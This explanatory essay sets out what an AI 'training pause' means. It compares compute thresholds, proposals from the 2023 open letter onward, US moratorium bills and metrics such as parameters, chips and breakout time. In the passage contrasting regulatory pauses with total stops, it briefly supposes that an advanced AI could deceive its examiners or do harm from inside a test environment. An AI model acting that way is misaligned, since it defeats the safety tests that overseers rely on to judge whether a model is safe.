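# Defining an AI pause as a halt to training runs above a compute threshold

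## What a training pause is and what it would stop

A training pause forbids training runs above a stated compute threshold while it is in force. Compute is the amount of calculation used to make an AI model, and whoever drafts the pause chooses the threshold. People in AI policy also use "pause" for a company's delay of one product, a general slowdown, or an indefinite worldwide ban. The narrow meaning suits anyone who has to draft or test a rule, because compliance depends on whether a developer's run exceeded a specific number.

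### Training runs and inference

The kind of AI model at issue is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the software turns an input into an output. An algorithm sets these numbers using examples that programmers supply. It measures how far each of the model's outputs is from the desired one, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run is this whole process, from the start to a finished model.

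Article II of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Prompting, which means writing instructions for a finished model, does not change the parameters, so it falls outside the definition even when better prompts greatly improve the answers.

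The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train models in stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One form, supervised fine-tuning, is further training on a chosen data set, such as a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct.

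The report rates post-training as only moderately demanding in compute. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A definition limited to pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of what makes new models better. The working definition uses the word "training" to cover both stages.

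Inference means running a model after it has been trained. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the chips perform inference, and the model's parameters don't change. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says that training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability) takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the same model afterwards. A halt would target training largely because a government has a better chance of finding a hundred thousand chips than a handful. Barnett warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference depends on how AI is currently built and may blur. It has already blurred a little, since "reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, without a new training run.

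### FLOP and compute thresholds

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.5 × 7.1, the example in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines the compute of a training run as the total number of these operations over the whole process.

FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS or FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision that *Article II* takes as its standard. At full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would take one such chip about 32 years, and 10,000 of them a little over a day. Actual runs take longer because chips fall short of full speed. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply equally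 to both runs, whereas a limit on speed would apply only to the run on 10,000 chips. A proposal can set either kind of limit, and some set both.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. A training pause requires a strict threshold, because a regulated one would still allow licensed or monitored runs.

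The best-known compute threshold in law is a precedent for measuring compute but not for a pause, because developers may still train models above it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, likewise required developers above a certain amount of compute to report to the government but did not stop them from training. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that advocates a halt, estimates that developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. A ban at the EU's threshold, if in force from the beginning, would have prevented all of them.

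### What the rule stops and what it leaves alone

The rule stops new training runs above a compute threshold. How drastic that is depends on how the threshold compares with the runs companies already do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimated that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are over the limit, and under the agreement people could go on using them, but nobody could start another run of that size. A limit set well above the largest current runs would stop nothing at first and would take effect only when a company wanted to exceed it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the estimate that the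 largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

The pause does not affect existing models or customers' use of them. The drafters' notes to *Article VII* of the book's treaty list existing versions of ChatGPT among the services that chips could legitimately keep running. The definition alone does not restrict release either, so a company that finished a large run before the pause began could start selling the model during it, unless another clause prevented that.

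Smaller training runs also continue, including much ordinary work, such as a hospital's image classifier or a university's experiments, and many commercial language models if the limit is high. Safety research on current models continues because testing a model for dangerous behaviour or studying its internal workings takes inference and comparatively little training. *Article IV* of the same draft also lets the treaty's executive council authorise runs above the limit, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

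A pause would prevent safety researchers from studying stronger models, and people disagree about how much that matters. Nora Belrose, an opponent of pausing, argued in an online debate in September 2023 that researchers need advanced models to experiment on and that theorising without them had led the field into dead ends. In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate, Scott Alexander (2023) reported that the handful of researchers he consulted said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He wanted broader surveys before relying on their answers, and so few conversations are thin evidence either way.

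The definition also allows research into more efficient methods, post-training that stays within the limit, and chip manufacturing, all of which make AI more capable. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post on pausing and company safety policies, raises the concern that a temporary ban on large runs alone could be followed by extraordinarily fast progress once it ended. Full proposals therefore add other rules to the ban. To keep the ban distinct from those rules, the table compares the bare definition with the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

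| Activity | Bare training pause | Agreement of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New run above the limit | Forbidden | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for specialised purposes |
| New run below the limit | Free | Free if small; larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Use of existing models | Free | Free, but larger groups of chips must be in monitored facilities |
| Research into better training methods | Free | Restricted where it advances AI towards superintelligence |
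| Production of AI chips | Free | Tracked from the factory |

An objection to something in the right-hand column, such as controls on what researchers may study, may be a good objection to that agreement, but it is not by itself an objection to a limit on training runs. A supporter of the limit then has to explain how it would last without the controls.

### Where the definition came from

The modern argument about pausing goes back to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, with 31,810 signatures. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange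 a pause quickly. The letter stated that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Laboratories were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and to make existing systems more reliable.

The letter did not say how to measure a system's power. It mentioned compute only in a call for tracking large pools of computing capacity and in a quotation from OpenAI about limiting the growth of compute for new models. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for a system's power, and that one way to draw the line would be to halt only the runs that used more than a set amount. This is an early version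 of the working definition, though the institute offered it as an example and gave no number. Elsewhere on the same page, the institute described its request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a third criterion, since models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute.

Even "more compute than GPT-4" would have been somewhat vague. As *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out, developers of most well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute, so a regulator would have had to get the figure from the company or rely on outside estimates.

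By the autumn the compute version had become common. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* was a series of posts that September by people who mostly took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Alexander complained that the participants could not agree on the basic meaning of "pause", but he found "at least some agreement" that in a successful one, governments would ban frontier models, for example those using more training compute than GPT-4, while smaller models and new applications would either go ahead freely or be subject to a regulator. *We're Not Ready* considers a similar idea, a moratorium legislated in the United States on training runs above a compute threshold set at the level of the leading models of the day. This is evidence of a shared vocabulary in one fairly small community, but it does not show that the wider public, or the thousands who signed the March letter, understood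 the word in that way.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) put the idea into treaty form, with a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power beyond which states would agree not to develop AI systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) described its "Compute Pause Button" as a strategy to temporarily halt the training of models beyond a computational threshold. Proposals for this kind of rule differ widely on where to set the threshold. The strict limits that *How to Catch a GPU* collects from them range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread.

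*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) assumes a pause of this kind. Its regime prohibits training runs above a specified compute threshold, permits inference on existing systems, and could allow some runs with small compute budgets or narrow, safe aims. Chip tracking, monitored data centres and limits on research are meant to keep the prohibition effective. Barnett gives no figure for the threshold. He examines whether governments could still impose the regime later, and does not ask them to impose it now. Inference is permitted on the judgement that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous; if someone trained one that was, its use would need monitoring too. Barnett usually calls the regime "restraint", so a search for "pause" alone could miss the paper.

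This is a common working definition with no official standing, and even committed advocates depart from it. The campaign group PauseAI, whose founder co-wrote the "Pause Button" paper, proposes that an international agency approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. It reserves the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" for systems whose developers would first have to guarantee safety. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists a freeze at current capabilities, a ban beyond some dangerous capability and a cap on chip ownership as alternatives, and calls a cap on compute per run suboptimal. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, a pause is a period in which a laboratory stays at a single level of capability while its compute keeps growing. A company that kept improving its models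 through runs below the legal limit would fully comply with a training pause but would not be pausing in the sense used in *Risk Ceilings*.

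## Finding out which pause a speaker means

Two people can agree on everything a company has done and still argue over whether it has paused. David Manheim ran into this problem in the online debate of September 2023. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023) he wrote that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium that had no details. He asked what it would include, when and how it would work, and what steps would lead to it. Dividing his questions more finely gives seven that anyone can put to a speech, a bill or a headline:

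1. Which activity stops?
2. What measure draws the line?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. Do they stop by choice, or does someone enforce it?
5. What starts it?
6. How long does it last?
7. What ends it?

Under the working definition, a training pause halts training runs above a compute threshold that someone has to choose. The definition leaves most other details open, so two people who accept it can still want very different policies.

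### How two speakers can both say "pause" and disagree

Speakers may disagree about whether a company has paused if it keeps a finished model from customers for two months while training the next one. Manheim suspected that a voluntary six-month pause would turn out to mean "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". A pause can also cover more than training. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause AI research and development as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he distinguishes this from postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while research continues. His group's model estimates that such a postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

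A threshold set at GPT-4 can combine several measures. PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three criteria: it has more than 10¹² parameters, its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of its training compute, DeepSeek-R1 is under both numerical limits, yet it is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Two supporters of "nothing beyond GPT-4" could therefore disagree about whether the pause would allow another model like it.

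In the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among industry leaders who have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses". But the entry on Hassabis records only that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A headline could correctly report either that he supports a pause or that he has no intention of stopping alone. Manheim rejected halts by a single company or country because he thought that nobody would believe them without assurances and that they would give an advantage to the least responsible developers.

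People who otherwise agree on a pause can disagree about enforcement, with some imagining that companies would keep a promise and others imagining inspectors and chip controls, with force as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Pause For Thought* records that Nora Belrose quoted this passage to show how a pause could lead to war. Her warning is a serious objection to a worldwide ban backed by military power, but it barely applies to asking a few companies to wait six months, where the obvious worry is that they would refuse.

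Some people want a halt now, and others want governments to be able to call one later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) makes a strong case for having the option, which he calls "building the brakes", but is less sure about particular ways of using it. A reporter could call both him and someone who wants a halt today supporters of a pause. The right time to pause may also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that pausing or slowing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and he now wants to slow down.

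In the 2023 debate, a common complaint about a six-month pause was that it would change nothing, because companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. Both are objections to "the pause", but they can't both apply to the same policy, so anyone defending a pause has to say which length they mean before answering either.

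Speakers often confuse how long a halt lasts with what ends it. In the comments on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a reader complained that she had treated the pause as a temporary measure by some countries, when its supporters meant a stopgap to make way for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that she couldn't see the difference, since a stopgap is temporary by definition. She was right that both are temporary, but the reader's point was that a stopgap ends when its replacement arrives, whereas a merely temporary measure may end on a date with nothing to follow it. Agreeing on a definition would not have settled their whole disagreement, because Belrose also thought a global pause highly unlikely.

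### The questions applied to actual proposals

In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander sorted the positions in the debate into four kinds of pause, plus the option of not pausing. One of the four, the "simple pause", is the pause requested in the 2023 letter. The organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for it, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander thinks this is because the letter was a compromise, and people signed it to support one or another of the positions it lay between. If he is right, a signature on the letter is very weak evidence of which pause the signer wanted.

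A "surgical pause" is also temporary, but its supporters want it to start just before someone builds a dangerous model, because safety researchers learn more from more advanced models. They want it to last almost as long as the leader's advantage over less careful rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, Alexander says, the right length would be 1.9999 years. A single leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is close, or how large the lead is. In 2023 a supporter of this plan would probably have voted against an immediate pause, alongside people who opposed every kind of pause.

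In a "regulatory pause", governments halt frontier development until they have set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to test new models for dangerous abilities. A "total stop" has no approval process. The choice between them depends on how far regulators can trust their tests. Someone who thinks an advanced AI could deceive its examiners, or do harm from inside the test environment, will expect the agency to approve a disastrous model sooner or later. Alexander doubted that a total stop could work for more than a few years, since other countries would carry on and both chips and training methods would keep improving, though he could imagine it gaining a few decades.

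Manheim's own proposal is close to the regulatory kind. He wanted an agreement among countries and international companies that would leave current systems in use and allow academic research on them. Regulators would decide which future models to ban, which need approval and which anyone may deploy. He also called on every country to immediately pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying systems larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body. Yet in the same post he wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, because there were no clear criteria, not enough willing parties and no reasonable way to monitor compliance. A poll that month could therefore have counted him as either supporting or opposing a pause.

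PauseAI wants individual countries to begin now and every UN member to sign a treaty later. The 9 October 2024 version of its proposal covers general AI systems and exempts narrow ones, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Yudkowsky took the most drastic position in March 2023, when he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved.

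| Position | What stops | Line | Who | Enforcement | Start | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (simple pause) | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | All AI laboratories | Voluntary, with governments as a fallback | At once | At least six months | No condition given |
| Surgical pause | Frontier development | Nearness to dangerous AI | The leading laboratory, or more | Can be voluntary | Just before dangerous AI | Up to the size of the lead | Rivals about to catch up |
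| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | Set by a regulator | Participating countries | Law, and pressure on other countries | At once | Until the agency is ready | Approval model by model |
| Total stop | All progress towards advanced AI | Not fixed | Everyone, as far as possible | States | At once | Years, perhaps decades | No planned end |
| Manheim | Training and deploying dangerous models | Negotiated categories; GPT-4's size at first | Countries and international companies | National laws and an international body | 2025, under laws passed earlier | Indefinite for each type of model | Experts agree that a type is safe enough |
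| PauseAI | Training of general AI; releases need approval | Parameters, FLOP or expected capability | All UN members | Treaty, agency and inspections | At once, country by country | Open | Safety and democratic control, perhaps never |
| Yudkowsky | Large training runs | A falling compute ceiling | Everyone | Treaty, with force if necessary | At once | Indefinite | No date |

Three of these halts are open-ended, but they would not be equally hard to end. Manheim's experts could lift the ban on one type of system while keeping it on others. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever be able to guarantee safety, in which case its halt would be permanent. An objection can also be decisive against one halt and irrelevant to another. The objection that China would catch up is strong against a long halt by American companies alone, but supporters of a surgical pause have already allowed for it, since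 they would resume before that happened.

Manheim wrote after the debate that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters were not proposing.

### Whether to keep the word

The word "pause" should arguably be dropped because it lumps together two projects with little in common. One is a permanent or very long global moratorium, which its supporters see as a way to make the world safe from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The other is slowing AI down to gain time for safety research or better laws.

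A permanent moratorium would need the great powers to agree that superintelligence threatens everyone, and an international institution with unusual authority over states and companies. Enforcement might have to include the threat of violence. The moratorium would also have to survive changes in how people build AI, because a rule written for today's huge training runs could become useless if someone found a method that didn't need them. Slowing AI development is less demanding. Strict safety rules, legal liability or high costs would each help a little, even without the others. One country could begin alone, and its government could act out of concern about cyberattacks or biological weapons without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

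Confusing a slowdown with a permanent moratorium can lead to two mistakes. People who think any pause needs a strict global treaty may dismiss modest measures that a single legislature could pass. Others may assume that a successful slowdown would grow into a permanent moratorium by itself, when a moratorium would need institutions that a slowdown doesn't create.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the word "pause" should be dropped. A surgical pause of a year or two is a real halt, so "slowing" describes it badly, and nobody intends it to be permanent. The same ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP could serve either project, depending on what ends it. If a speaker said "moratorium" or "slowing" instead, a listener would still have to ask which activity stops and who has to comply.

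The word also has a somewhat settled meaning among some people. A commenter on *What's in a Pause?* reported that friends who talked about a government-enforced pause most often meant a limit on the compute for training large language models. This is only one person's circle, but it matches the partial agreement that Alexander found among the debaters. Keeping the word and defining it at first use is simpler than replacing it, because existing letters and bills already contain it and a new term would have to be explained to everyone who knows the old one. Where there is no room for a definition, as in a headline, "halt to large training runs" is clearer than "pause" and only a few words longer.

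Carlsmith offers a more precise vocabulary. His general term is "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Within this, he distinguishes "red-lighting", halting further progress, from "green-lighting", approving the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks international green-lighting would be harder to arrange, because a body that evaluated models for several countries might need access to algorithms that those countries want to keep secret. The distinction makes it easier to notice when someone proposes a halt without explaining how development would resume.

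### Slowdown, ban, moratorium and pacing

A slowdown is any measure that makes AI capabilities grow more slowly. A training pause would normally have this effect, but other measures can have it without pausing training. PauseAI gives two examples alongside its main proposal: banning training on copyrighted material, and holding developers criminally liable when people use their models to commit crimes.

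The word "ban" suggests no particular end, but a ban can come with conditions for lifting it. In a statement that the U.S. Senate bill quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. This prohibition would end under conditions similar to those for PauseAI's pause, but it forbids a result and sets no limit on compute. A company could therefore train an enormous model and maintain that the model would not be superintelligent.

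A moratorium is a formal suspension, by law or agreement, with or without an end date. The 2023 letter used the word for a halt imposed by governments, as distinct from a voluntary pause, but few later writers have kept that distinction.

The term "pacing" came into the debate in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but did not call on anyone to stop or slow down now. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wanted coordination "to slow down the race". News coverage partly blurred the difference between pacing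 and pausing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", so a reader could easily have concluded that the employees had asked for a pause.

The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. The definition doesn't specify whether training stops, and the paper's options include some that would stop it and some that would let it continue. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run finished models for customers. This would be stricter than a training pause, because companies could not do even small training runs.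 The group regards it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Those rules could reserve most compute for customers and safety research, keep the newest models out of AI research for some months, or set a ceiling on the risk that a company may create.

Amodei, who had signed the employees' statement, ruled out the first option when he took up the term in September. Pacing, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. His plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,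 Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland replied the next day that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Part of the dispute is about wording, since Amodei excludes from "pacing" something that Lifland's group includes, but most of it is substantive. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow, so he wants an early halt that might persuade China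 to negotiate. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

### Moratoriums on state laws and on data centres

In American politics, an "AI moratorium" may mean a halt to regulating AI rather than to training it. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) used "pause" in the headline and "moratorium" in the text. AI companies could have carried on with fewer rules to follow.

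The Senate removed the clause early on 1 July 2025 by adopting Senator Marsha Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1, with only Senator Thom Tillis against (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). The Press Gallery's floor log describes the amendment only as related to AI regulation, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* explains that it removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulations. By then, the moratorium would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money. The 99 senators voted to let states keep regulating AI, so the vote is not evidence that they rejected a halt to AI development. In June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal again sought to override state AI laws, this time for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt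 state laws for 3 years*.

The other American moratorium, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and protection against higher electricity bills. Even then, the ban would last until one of those laws expressly ended it. The bill covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. It would also stop exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

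Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", as a moratorium, and as a way to slow AI down. The release cites the 2023 letter in support, although the letter's signers had asked for a halt to training, not construction. It also reports that more than 100 American communities had already adopted their own data-centre moratoriums. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes it more plainly as a "temporary prohibition" on building and expanding data centres.

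The bill contains no limit on training runs. The day after it passed, a company could start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips it had already installed. Over several years the freeze would probably restrain training, as American companies ran out of places to put new chips, but it would equally restrain inference, which a training pause does not limit.

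## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

Most people who draft a training pause base the limit on compute, though few of them think it measures danger well. They would rather stop dangerous models directly, but a company has to know whether a run is allowed before starting it, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

### The case for counting compute

Larger training runs have generally produced better models. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas for how a model's performance improves as developers add parameters, data and compute. The compute used to train the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, a rise that Al Ramiah and colleagues connect with many of the best-known advances in AI.

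*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) also gives practical reasons for choosing compute. A developer has to plan how many chips it needs and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute before the run begins, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. The count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Because frontier runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold affects a few rich companies and spares universities, small firms and hobbyists.

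A very large run is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think its size and power use would reveal a data centre with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A government can therefore enforce a ban on huge runs more easily than a ban on small ones, even if some small runs are dangerous.

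The main objection is that compute is an input to training and only loosely indicates what the resulting model can do. An enormous weather-forecasting model could exceed the limit while a smaller model good at designing pathogens stayed under it. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit weakens over time. Pistillo and colleagues accept both points and conclude that a compute threshold should come with a way to update it and serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" rather than as an end in itself.

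That conclusion fits a reporting law better than it fits a pause. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time to paperwork and tests, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from using the model. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to explain why a further check wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a reliable enough check, and that a single failure could be irreversible.

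### Parameters, money, chips and named models

Parameter count is even easier to check than compute, since anyone with access to a model's files can count the parameters. But a developer can halve a model's size, train it on twice as much data and use roughly the same compute. A limit on parameters alone would push developers towards smaller models trained for longer. PauseAI avoids this by combining its parameter limit with its two other tests.

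California's bill SB 1047 originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered those models only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. That condition would protect smaller companies, but as chips get cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer cover it. A pause needs to keep covering such runs as they get cheaper, because more people can then afford them.

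A limit on the number of chips would let inspectors act before any training starts. Scher and colleagues include one alongside their limit on training runs, requiring any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A chip limit would work badly as the only rule. It restricts inference as much as training, so a company with a huge number of customers would break it just by serving them. A small cluster could also complete a large training run without breaking the limit, given enough time.

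Regulators could limit the speed of a cluster instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals use a figure of 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. A cluster that fast could in theory finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours. The speed at which chips read memory and exchange data also affects how much training they can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use these measures in secondary checks, but think they are too complex and variable to trigger a pause.

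The 2023 open letter set the line at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which anyone can understand. That line also draws on experience, since people had used GPT-4 and the world had coped. But an inspector needs a number, and PauseAI's is 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If so, PauseAI takes GPT-4 as its standard but sets the limit at about half of GPT-4's training compute, which would forbid a repeat of that run.

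### Testing what a model can do

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. They use compute instead because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. Testing after training would be too late for their purpose, because a dangerous model would already exist, a few chips would be enough to run it, and governments would have to control inference as well as training.

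Developers can test a model partway through a training run. Under the treaty draft, inspectors can ask for intermediate copies of the model in runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and halt the run if they see worrying abilities. But a good test result doesn't exempt a run above 10²⁴ FLOP from the draft's limit. One reason for this kind of caution, given by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is that a test for dangerous capabilities can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. Aviation regulators can put figures on risk because they have a long record of accidents, and advanced AI has no such record.

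They do want to use tests to revise the compute limit. If a new model trained with less compute matched an older one's scores on a broad set of tests, regulators would lower the limit. The tests would only have to show that training has become more efficient, so nobody would have to identify when a model becomes dangerous.

Unpredictability is also an argument against using compute, because we can't be sure that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is safe if we can't predict what a run of a given size will produce. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would lead to dangerous capabilities, so they set the limit low. They favor measuring compute because it allows at least a rough estimate of the danger in time to act.

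### Time needed to reach a dangerous system

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. This interval is called breakout time, and an AI pause could use it to set limits. Governments would choose which models and how many chips to permit so that a skilled, well-funded team that decided to cheat would still need two or three years to build a dangerous system. A dangerous system might be one that could improve itself without human help, or one that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

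The case for using time is that AI models now help to build their successors. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research (Del Schlangen, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, Reason, 2026). If progress speeds up like this, the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system could take far less than a fifth of the time. A limit just below the dangerous level might then fail even if every permitted model were harmless, because someone breaking the limit could cover the remaining distance before anyone noticed.

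Drafters who used breakout time could permit stronger models if each company held fewer chips, or more chips if the permitted models were weaker. They might also have to order companies to delete some existing models. Deletion would not help with models whose weights are already public, so a cheater could start from at least the best of those.

Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Enrichment proceeds at a known rate, so inspectors could calculate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The AI figure is a forecast of how fast a secret project would advance, so a generous target is partly a margin for error. If a three-year estimate were three times too long, a year would still remain. A company also couldn't tell from a breakout time whether it was allowed to start a training run next week, so breakout time works better as a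 method for choosing a limit in FLOP or chips than as the limit itself.

### A ban that lists forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, defines its target by capability. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute threshold for the ban or the pause.

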